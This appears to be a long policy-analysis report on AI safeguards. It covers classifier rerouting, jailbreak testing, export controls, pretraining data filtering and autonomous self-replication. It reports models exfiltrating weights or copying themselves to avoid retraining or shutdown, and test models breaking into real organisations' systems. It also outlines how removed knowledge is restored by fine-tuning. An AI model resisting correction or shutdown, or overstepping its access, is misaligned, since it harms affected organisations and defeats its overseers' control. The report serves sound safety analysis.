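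The $1 estimate for a false positive is too low for some users. A student gets a slightly worse answer, but a drug researcher who needs the strong model may lose weeks of work. If false positives cost $100 on average, the classifier in the example would break even on pathogens.

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers affected biologists far more than the average user. Anthropic reported that the classifiers rerouted something in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that figure averages over all users, including the many who use the model to write software or analyze contracts. For biologists, the false positive rate was far above 1 percent, because the classifiers blocked almost all biology requests, including almost all of the harmless ones. In the example, that would be nearly 10 million harmless requests.

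On August 7 Anthropic announced an update that had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what to block and what to allow. It asked experts to comment, then used the rules to produce new training examples and retrained the classifier. Afterward people could usually ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology without being switched from Fable 5 to Opus, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, and the company said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

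### How well the classifiers hold

Most of the published evidence on attacks concerns cybersecurity. When testers gave Fable 5 offensive hacking tasks without trying to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept it from making any progress. Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack the safeguards in a bug bounty, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behavior. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

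Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing gives only limited reassurance. The previous section's rule for clean test records also applies to hours of effort. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without one shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every 330 hours. A few full-time attackers could put in 330 hours within a month. Anthropic aims to make such jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale, but it doesn't expect to rule them out.

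A weapons project takes many steps, which helps the defender. Suppose an attacker needs help with 20 dangerous steps and the classifier misses 1 percent of requests at random. Each step would take about 100 attempts, so the attacker would make about 2,000 requests in total, leaving a record of about 1,980 blocked ones. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same trick works at every step. Splitting the project into harmless-looking questions or spreading it over many accounts also weakens it, and traffic is stored for 30 days partly to catch such attacks.

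Classifiers do not protect against theft of the model. According to Anthropic, if a highly sophisticated and well-funded state made a determined attempt, it would have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the parameters. The company did not think any state was prioritizing this. A model that had never learned the biology would be much less useful to anyone who stole it.

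### The computing cost

In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that a set of classifiers meant to block weapons questions added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of running a model. A company that spends $1 billion a year answering requests would spend $237 million more.

A redesigned version in January 2026 added only about 1 percent to the computation required. A small check that uses the main model's internal signals screens all traffic, and a larger classifier examines only the exchanges that look suspicious. To illustrate with invented figures, if the small check adds 0.5 percent to the computation for every exchange and the larger classifier adds 25 percent for one exchange in 50, the total increase is 1 percent.

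Both figures are for classifiers that came before Fable 5's and covered fewer topics, so they are only a rough guide to the figures for Fable 5. But if the overhead is still near 1 percent, computing power is now a minor part of the resources needed to enforce a behavior ban. Staff time may be a larger part. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards.

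### The export controls of June 2026

The US government cut off access to both models three days after the launch and ten days after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| June 12 | The government learns that Amazon researchers have found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It applies export controls that bar foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspends both models for all users. |
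| June 26 | The government allows Mythos 5 to return for a set of US organizations. |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls. |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new classifier. |

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

The Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's new classifier blocks their bypass method more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests from programmers doing ordinary coding and debugging.

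In Anthropic's view, the bypass exposed no ability unique to Fable 5. The company gave the same problems to other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit. If this is right, the suspension denied attackers only what they could get elsewhere, while legitimate users lost the whole model for more than two weeks.

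The government has said much less. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Lutnick didn't say in the statement how dangerous the officials thought the bypass was. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this is the company's account of their opinion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also says the government approved the new safeguards.

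Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a violation. Fable 5 did something its safeguards were supposed to stop, which would violate a literal ban on that behavior. Anthropic would rather judge a jailbreak by how much the attacker gained. It has begun drafting a 0-to-4 severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors.

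Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Just before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to discover it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

This approach fits the weapons red line in the Beijing scientists' list, which forbids AI systems to *substantially increase* anyone's ability to design such weapons. It also avoids shutting down a useful product over a trivial risk. But if each company measures its model against what other companies' models already do, the baseline rises as those models improve, and all of them can become more dangerous together without any jailbreak scoring highly.

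Anthropic has since relaxed its own restrictions in the next version, Fable 5.1, which may look for software vulnerabilities but still may not write exploits for them. This allows much of what the Amazon researchers needed a bypass to get in June. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the change, together with better classifiers, reduced cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool by about 60 percent.

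### Vetted access for biologists

At the launch in June, Anthropic promised that some biomedical researchers would be able to use the model without the biology safeguards within weeks, though the cybersecurity safeguards would stay in place. Anthropic's own scientists could already use it without the biology safeguards, and they reported that it had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. Nine of the 14 proteins they targeted yielded strong drug candidates.

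Outside scientists waited longer. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that there was a swift backlash when AI researchers learned the system would reroute questions on subjects such as biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, which describes results from a combination of Mythos and Opus models, acknowledges that life science research tasks were still blocked in the company's most capable model.

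Anthropic then set up the Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the US government. It had enrolled the first participants by the time it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, when only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current arrangement, under which life scientists can apply to the program and vetted organizations get access. The main barrier is the vetting rather than the price, which starts at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output, less than the $10 and $50 that Fable 5 cost at launch.

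Vetting helps because it lowers the base rate of malicious requests. If one biology request in a million is malicious among the general public but only one in 100 million is among verified laboratories, the developer can relax the classifier for the laboratories and still let through fewer malicious requests per million. The developer can also hold a named institution responsible. But vetting works worst for people with good intentions and little standing, such as an independent researcher, a new company or a university in a country that the US government distrusts, and a malicious employee of a respectable laboratory would still pass it.

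### What other developers do

OpenAI has a similar system. Its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes two layers of monitoring for biology. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation is about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the answer would be dangerous. OpenAI also offered a less restricted version to vetted life scientists. In cybersecurity, it runs a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in that program and finds Anthropic's equivalent similar. Elon Musk's xAI reported in 2025 that it had added filters to Grok 4 to block requests about biological and chemical weapons.

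The largest developers seem to be converging on using classifiers for the public and relaxing safeguards for vetted users. A company that didn't use classifiers could sell biologists a more convenient product, which is one reason Anthropic wants regulation to apply the same rules to all frontier developers.

### A behavior ban for some users and a capability restriction for others

The arrangement is now close to a pure behavior ban for someone who asks Fable 5 about a blood test, because the model answers with its full ability and would decline only if the conversation turned toward weapons. For a professional virologist without vetted access, it is a capability restriction, because the virologist cannot use the model's best virology even for harmless purposes. Anthropic has withheld that ability from the virologist just as it withheld Mythos Preview from almost everyone in April, although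 the virologist can still use Fable 5 to write software.

At launch, the restriction covered nearly all of biology. By August it covered mainly professional research, and vetted users have since gained access to part of that. Better classifiers and vetting can loosen the restriction further, but some work will probably stay restricted because no classifier can distinguish between two identical requests.

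The burden falls mostly on biologists and security professionals. Where Anthropic charges by usage, it bills for requests that the biology classifier blocks before an answer begins, and bills separately for the answer from Opus. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. Business customers in every field initially had to accept the 30 days of data storage, though Anthropic later began offering eligible companies ways to avoid it.

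A rerouted user loses more when the gap between the two models is larger. On one test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards. That test covers many sciences, so the small difference is weak evidence about virology. On a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent, and the newer Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent with its safeguards off.

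Because the gap on protein design is narrow, users rerouted to the weaker model lose little there, but rerouting is also less useful as a safeguard. Opus 5.5 did better on that test than Mythos 5.1, whose biology capabilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted users. Rerouting a dangerous question to a weaker model is safe only while that model is too weak to help or has strong safeguards of its own. As all its models improve, the developer has to put classifiers on the fallback model too, or keep an older model running as the fallback.

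None of this works for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs one can simply leave the classifiers out.

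## Removing weapons knowledge during training

Once people can download a model, refusal training protects it little better than classifiers do. Anyone who has the model's parameters can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to make safeguards withstand fine-tuning consistently failed within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the parameters. Some open-weight models have few safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

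In the formula for expected violations, s is the chance that a safeguard stops a violation, and it therefore falls to almost zero once a determined user downloads the model. A developer who wants to publish the parameters and still respect the red line has to lower c, the chance that the model can do the harm. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same research, explains that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it never refuses.

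### How long gating can hold

Open-weight models also limit what closed developers can achieve by restricting access to a capability. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index.

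The lag in hacking seems to be longer. Epoch AI puts it at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the lag at 4 to 7 months for two recent models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones.

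A company that limits an ability to vetted users therefore has perhaps half a year before anyone can download something similar. For example, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and with a lag of six or seven months, open-weight models would match its hacking skill by October or November. As early as June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had settled the debate over withholding Mythos.

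A half-year delay is still useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the gated model to find and fix flaws first, but it is much less useful in biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that capable models might let people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defense would take years even in the best case. Gating could protect against such weapons for longer only if developers of open-weight models left the dangerous knowledge out.

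### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to leave it out is to delete the relevant documents before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that could serve as a stand-in for weapons knowledge:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on dual-use biology and drew up a list of telltale terms.
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. More than 90 percent of documents had too few of them to need a closer look, and stayed in.
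3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled examples, read the remaining documents and picked out the ones that were really about dangerous biology.
4. The team trained new models from scratch on what was left.

The researchers also tried skipping the third step and deleting every document that the word search flagged. This removed 8.4 percent of the main training data and 9.4 percent of the higher-quality data used at the end of training. With the classifier, they removed only about 5 percent of the higher-quality data. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

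The models had 6.9 billion parameters each. The team tested them on a multiple-choice benchmark where always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent. To correct for this, the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version that presented each answer without the others. On this version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as an unfiltered model.

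The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtering held up more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training. They also fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a business might harmlessly do with its own documents. This quickly disabled one of the safeguards added after training but restored none of the filtered biology knowledge.

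Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier research, but an attacker could manage it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack takes about 10 hours on a high-end chip and costs about $50. The training text could be much harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the benchmark and its collection of documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and those documents are fairly harmless. Making a collection that taught real weapons work would require rarer expertise.

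Filtering therefore probably stops a novice who downloads a model and asks it questions, which is the kind of person Anthropic's lower weapons threshold is about. It is less effective against a team with a machine-learning engineer and a biologist. If one such team retrained the model and posted the result online, novices could download that version instead.

### Choosing what to delete

Filtering depends on how accurately the filter classifies documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the dangerous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were dangerous. A stricter definition of danger would spare many of the harmless documents but miss more of the dangerous ones.

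Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with its filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built six kinds of classifier. The most accurate one on their test documents used a large model that needed too much compute to run on all the training data, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a small classifier had flagged. Models trained on the data filtered this way scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than models trained on unfiltered data, probably because the test documents, which other models had written, didn't resemble real web pages closely enough.

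The small classifier worked better alone. It lowered the model's score on dangerous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would give 25, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Chen and colleagues call this a one-third reduction because the score above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model's score was close to chance to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that could meaningfully help a weapons program.

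Deleting passages instead of whole documents keeps more useful text, since an otherwise useful article about farming may have one sentence about a pathogen. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. After they removed individual tokens from the training data, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30.

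Models trained without the medical tokens were also easier to teach to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, they refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and other questions no more often. Models trained with whole documents filtered out, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer could therefore combine removal with a behavior ban, though the result may depend on how the filter works.

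*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also uses the deleted documents during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on removed medical text, making the model worse at predicting it. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model up to the unfiltered model's level, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about 20 times as much, but still only about 0.01 percent of the model's original training text.

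### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering training data produces one model with one set of abilities, so a company that wanted a version with virology knowledge for vetted laboratories and one without it for everyone else would have to pay for two training runs. The company could instead confine that knowledge to certain parameters and delete them from the public version.

Shilov and colleagues tested this kind of removal on biology knowledge in a model trained on Wikipedia. Articles labeled as biology could change only a reserved set of parameters, and the rest of the model was trained to work with that set switched off. Erasing the reserved set after training removed much of the model's biology knowledge. The method slowed general learning by 6 percent, and restoring the biology knowledge took about as much fine-tuning as it did after filtering biology out of the training data.

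Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be turned on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. They tested models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and at each size a model with modules deleted performed much like one trained on filtered data. Deleting modules affected performance on the restricted subjects more in larger models.

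Modules also work better than filtering when the training data is poorly labeled. When the researchers left half the data unlabeled, a filtered model predicted the restricted text as well as an ordinary model does 85 percent of the way through training, while a model with modules predicted it only as well as an ordinary model does 60 percent of the way through. This is probably because once a module has begun to specialize in virology, unlabeled virology text also mostly changes that module.

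Amodei has cited this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, since a developer could delete the modules before publishing a model. But the tests measured how well the models predicted text, and the attackers had only about half a million tokens to retrain them with. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

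### Why unlearning has been less durable

Developers try to make a finished model unlearn a subject by training it to do badly on that subject or to scramble the internal signals the subject triggers. In most experiments, this seems to have blocked access to the knowledge while leaving much of it in place, so a little retraining restored access. Rathi and Radford's unlearned model started out worse at medicine than their filtered models, but it needed only one-thirteenth as much fine-tuning as the token-filtered model to recover. Roland and colleagues also found that fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of the unlearning method they tried.

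Suppressing knowledge after training can still improve on filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues got their best results across most attacks by combining filtering with circuit breaking, a technique that diverts a model's internal signals when a forbidden subject comes up.

### What it costs to reverse the removal

The studies differ in what they removed and how they measured recovery, so their results give only a rough sense of scale.

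| Study | What was missing | Size of model | What restored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dual-use biology | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | 12 to 20 hours on one chip |

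Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Developers usually publish the parameters of such models, and their preferred safeguard has been to filter viruses out of the training data. Restoring the ability to model viral proteins cost less than $80, even for the largest model, and the necessary data was available because most viral sequences are public.

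More encouragingly, filtering did more damage to the unwanted ability in larger models in all three studies that tested this for filtering alone (Maiwald's, Roland's and Rathi's). In the protein models, the cost of recovering the ability also rose steeply with size, from almost nothing for the smallest to tens of dollars for the largest. That cost might become a real obstacle for a model hundreds of times larger, but this is an extrapolation. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover the ability, but in the protein models that share rose with size.

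### Search and reasoning

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, choosing ones that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Their filtered models did well once the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

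A model that can search the web could therefore recover much of what the filter removed, wherever the text is public. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could have run the search without the model, so the model adds little. This is a good reply for a single fact, but it is weaker for an AI agent that can read hundreds of papers, pick out the few that matter and work out how they apply to the user's problem.

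The same weakness could be useful in a closed model, because the developer could train one filtered model and connect it to a restricted library of virology papers only for vetted scientists.

Reasoning is a harder problem because a model may be able to infer the missing knowledge from what remains. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, though trained on English documents, learned some basic French, apparently from stray French phrases in them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether unsafe abilities can emerge from filtered data and whether larger models need more filtering. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling capabilities, also lists the combining of harmless pieces as an unsolved problem.

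The protein models offer mixed evidence. When Maiwald and colleagues removed some families of viruses from the training data, the models did not learn those families from the others. But when they fine-tuned a filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins, it closed 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score on viral proteins. None of these experiments used a language model known to be larger than 6.9 billion parameters, so they can't show how much of the removed knowledge a frontier model could work out from ordinary textbooks. Filtering is probably better at withholding obscure details, such as the results of a particular experiment, than at withholding anything a good scientist could work out.

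### What medicine and biology lose

Removing a subject during training weakens harmless knowledge most in closely related areas. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine raised the error on biology questions about a third as much as on medical questions, and hardly affected other subjects. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filters mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology.

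*Deep Ignorance* found, reassuringly, that harmless biology knowledge survived, but its test excluded virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the dangerous questions. Those are the fields that could lose the most knowledge, and they would matter a great deal to someone developing a vaccine.

Mistakes in a data filter are also harder to correct than mistakes in a classifier, which a developer can retrain without retraining the model, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. If a filter removed too much, the developer would have to train the model again or add the material later, and until then even a vetted virologist couldn't get that knowledge from the model. Users of an open-weight model can restore the material themselves by fine-tuning, which costs a vaccine laboratory the same $80 it costs an attacker. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous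 data, which would keep it from the attacker while still letting the laboratory use it.

### Why the method doesn't carry over to hacking, replication or deception

Filtering suits weapons biology because the subject depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked for them when it had failed for toxic language. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. A model can produce toxic language without specialized facts, and it may need examples of that language to learn what to avoid.

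Hacking draws on both facts and general skill. A developer could delete manuals for particular attacks. Roland and colleagues built a cybersecurity module, but they filled it with research papers and measured only how well the model predicted such papers. Much of the general skill, however, comes from ordinary programming. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 result in which GLM 5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser to locate the flaws and build working attacks before users had received the fixes. A model trained without security fixes would be worse at attacking software and also at writing secure software.

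Self-replication has even less literature of its own to delete. To copy itself to another computer, a program has to find its files, move them, and start them running, all routine tasks in server management. Even a small open-weight model has copied itself in tests. A developer who removed everything that teaches these steps would leave AI agents unable to do much of the work companies pay for.

Deception appears in novels, histories, court records and advice on negotiating, and a model that didn't understand it could not spot a fraudulent email. Chen and colleagues propose deleting only research papers that describe how an AI system might cheat in training, sabotage work or scheme against its developers. This might leave a model less able to do such things and less inclined to try. They did not test the idea, and a capable model could still work out that an overseer sees only what the model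 reports.

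## Autonomous replication

An AI system replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. Replication looked like one of the easier behaviors to define and ban. The ability was almost absent in early 2023 and fairly common by 2026, so there is a record of what developers did as AI systems gained it.

### What replication involves

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from April 2025, splits replication across the internet into four parts:

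1. Obtaining resources, meaning money or computers.
2. Getting hold of the model's weights, which is another name for its parameters.
3. Starting a copy on the new computer.
4. Keeping it running and out of human control.

Most of the skills needed for autonomous replication are routine server management, which makes the ability hard to remove in training. Renting a server, moving a 100-gigabyte file to it and starting a language model there cover most of the first three parts, and restarting the service whenever a machine fails is close to the fourth. Only a few of the skills, such as faking an identity document or hiding from the people in charge, have few legitimate uses.

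### Copying on instruction

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested the simplest version of the task in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They built agents from 32 open-weight models and gave each one ten tries. They told the agent to "replicate yourself as a new running instance" in a second, sealed-off virtual computer and gave it the credentials for that computer. They gave no step-by-step directions and left out some of the necessary software. A trial succeeded only if both the copied model and the program that operates it answered messages.

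Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, and two of them succeeded in seven of ten trials. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. The correlation between success and general ability was 0.69.

If the red line forbids the ability to self-replicate, eleven models that anyone could download had already violated it, and nobody can withdraw them. None of these trials violated a red line against unauthorized copying, because the researchers had asked for the copy and supplied the key.

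RepliBench covers more of the difficulties an agent would meet outside a laboratory, but tests them separately. It has 20 families of tasks, and AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. The testers told each model to do one part of replication, such as opening a simulated cloud account or taking weights from a protected server. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true in 9 families.

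Ten attempts is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time has a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.93¹⁰). The results are more useful for showing what a model can't do, since a model that fails at a necessary part of replication probably can't replicate. But a failure may not mean that a model lacks the ability, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to finish the task.

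AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models were still better at getting money and computers than at starting copies of themselves and keeping those copies running.

In May 2026, the research group Palisade tested hacking and self-replication in a single task (Air, Volkov et al., 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). It told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a complete, working AI system on it. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights are on their developers' servers, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead.

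| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

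Opus 4.6 came out only nine months after Opus 4, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. In a further test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and copied itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy reached one in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

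The targets were easy, however. Each had one simple flaw, no defenses, and login details stored where real servers rarely keep them. The prompt also named the server to attack. On the real internet, an agent would have to find a poorly defended machine with the costly processors that language models need, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck.

### Copying without instruction

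All of these experiments measured capability. Evidence on propensity is thinner, and the results depend heavily on the circumstances. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite several experiments that gave models a reason to escape. In one, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When it had the opportunity, it copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control group. In another, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under pressure to keep a service running. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without being told to.

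In the formula for expected violations, p seems close to zero in ordinary work but can be very high in situations built to provoke copying. It is hard to say how often such situations will arise by accident.

People may also start replication deliberately. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes experts who worry more about criminals using AI agents than about agents acting on their own. A ban on copying "without human approval" would arguably not cover this case, because the criminal would have approved the copying. The law already prohibits breaking into other people's computers, so a red line on cyberattacks would probably address this case better than one on replication.

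### How company policies changed

Anthropic and OpenAI both first treated replication as a serious warning sign. Pan and colleagues note that OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, listed self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made replication a trigger for ASL-3, which requires stricter safeguards and security. Air and colleagues describe how both companies later lowered its status.

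| Date | Policy | Status of replication |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Triggers ASL-3 safeguards |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | A "checkpoint" that does not require ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Moves from the "tracked" to the "research" category, so it no longer holds up a release |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Absent from the ASL-3 thresholds |

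Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which illustrates the middle stage, sets thresholds for weapons and automated AI research. It lists replication as an example of other abilities that "may warrant similar attention". Its checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic would aim to have roughly ASL-3 security in place, publish an update and begin testing for further risks. A model's ability to copy itself would not have triggered anything on its own.

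In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had replaced the autonomy tasks specified in its first policy before updating the policy itself. It called the original tasks placeholders and considered the new ones a stronger test. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that update, points out that the new policy also dropped the term "containment" and referred only to security. Containment was supposed to cover a model copying itself out as well as people stealing it, though not fully at ASL-3.

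The companies may have lowered their thresholds because their models were about to reach them, and the timing is consistent with this. According to Pan and colleagues, some models could already replicate in June 2024, four months before Anthropic's first change, although nobody had yet published this finding. OpenAI made its change soon after their paper came out. Anthropic dropped replication from its thresholds in the same month that it released Opus 4.6, which later did best in Palisade's test.

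The timing of these changes doesn't show why the companies made them. In its notes on successive versions of its policy, Anthropic gave only general reasons, such as keeping safeguards proportionate to risk, and none specific to replication. OpenAI explained that its research categories are for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. There is a reasonable case for both decisions, because a system that copies itself does little damage unless it also hacks, steals or resists shutdown, and a threshold that small open-weight models meet is a poor guide to which models need the strictest safeguards. Still, neither company's policy now makes a release depend on whether the model can replicate, even though models are much better at replicating than they were when the policies included that condition.

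### Real intrusions during tests

A model can violate a red line before its developer has decided whether to release it. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that across 141,006 test runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The company found a fourth incident in August.

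In each exercise, Claude had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that its released models have, as is normal when testing what a model can do.

- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It recognized that the company was real, assumed that the exercise included it, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
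- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, and stopped when it realized that the target was real.

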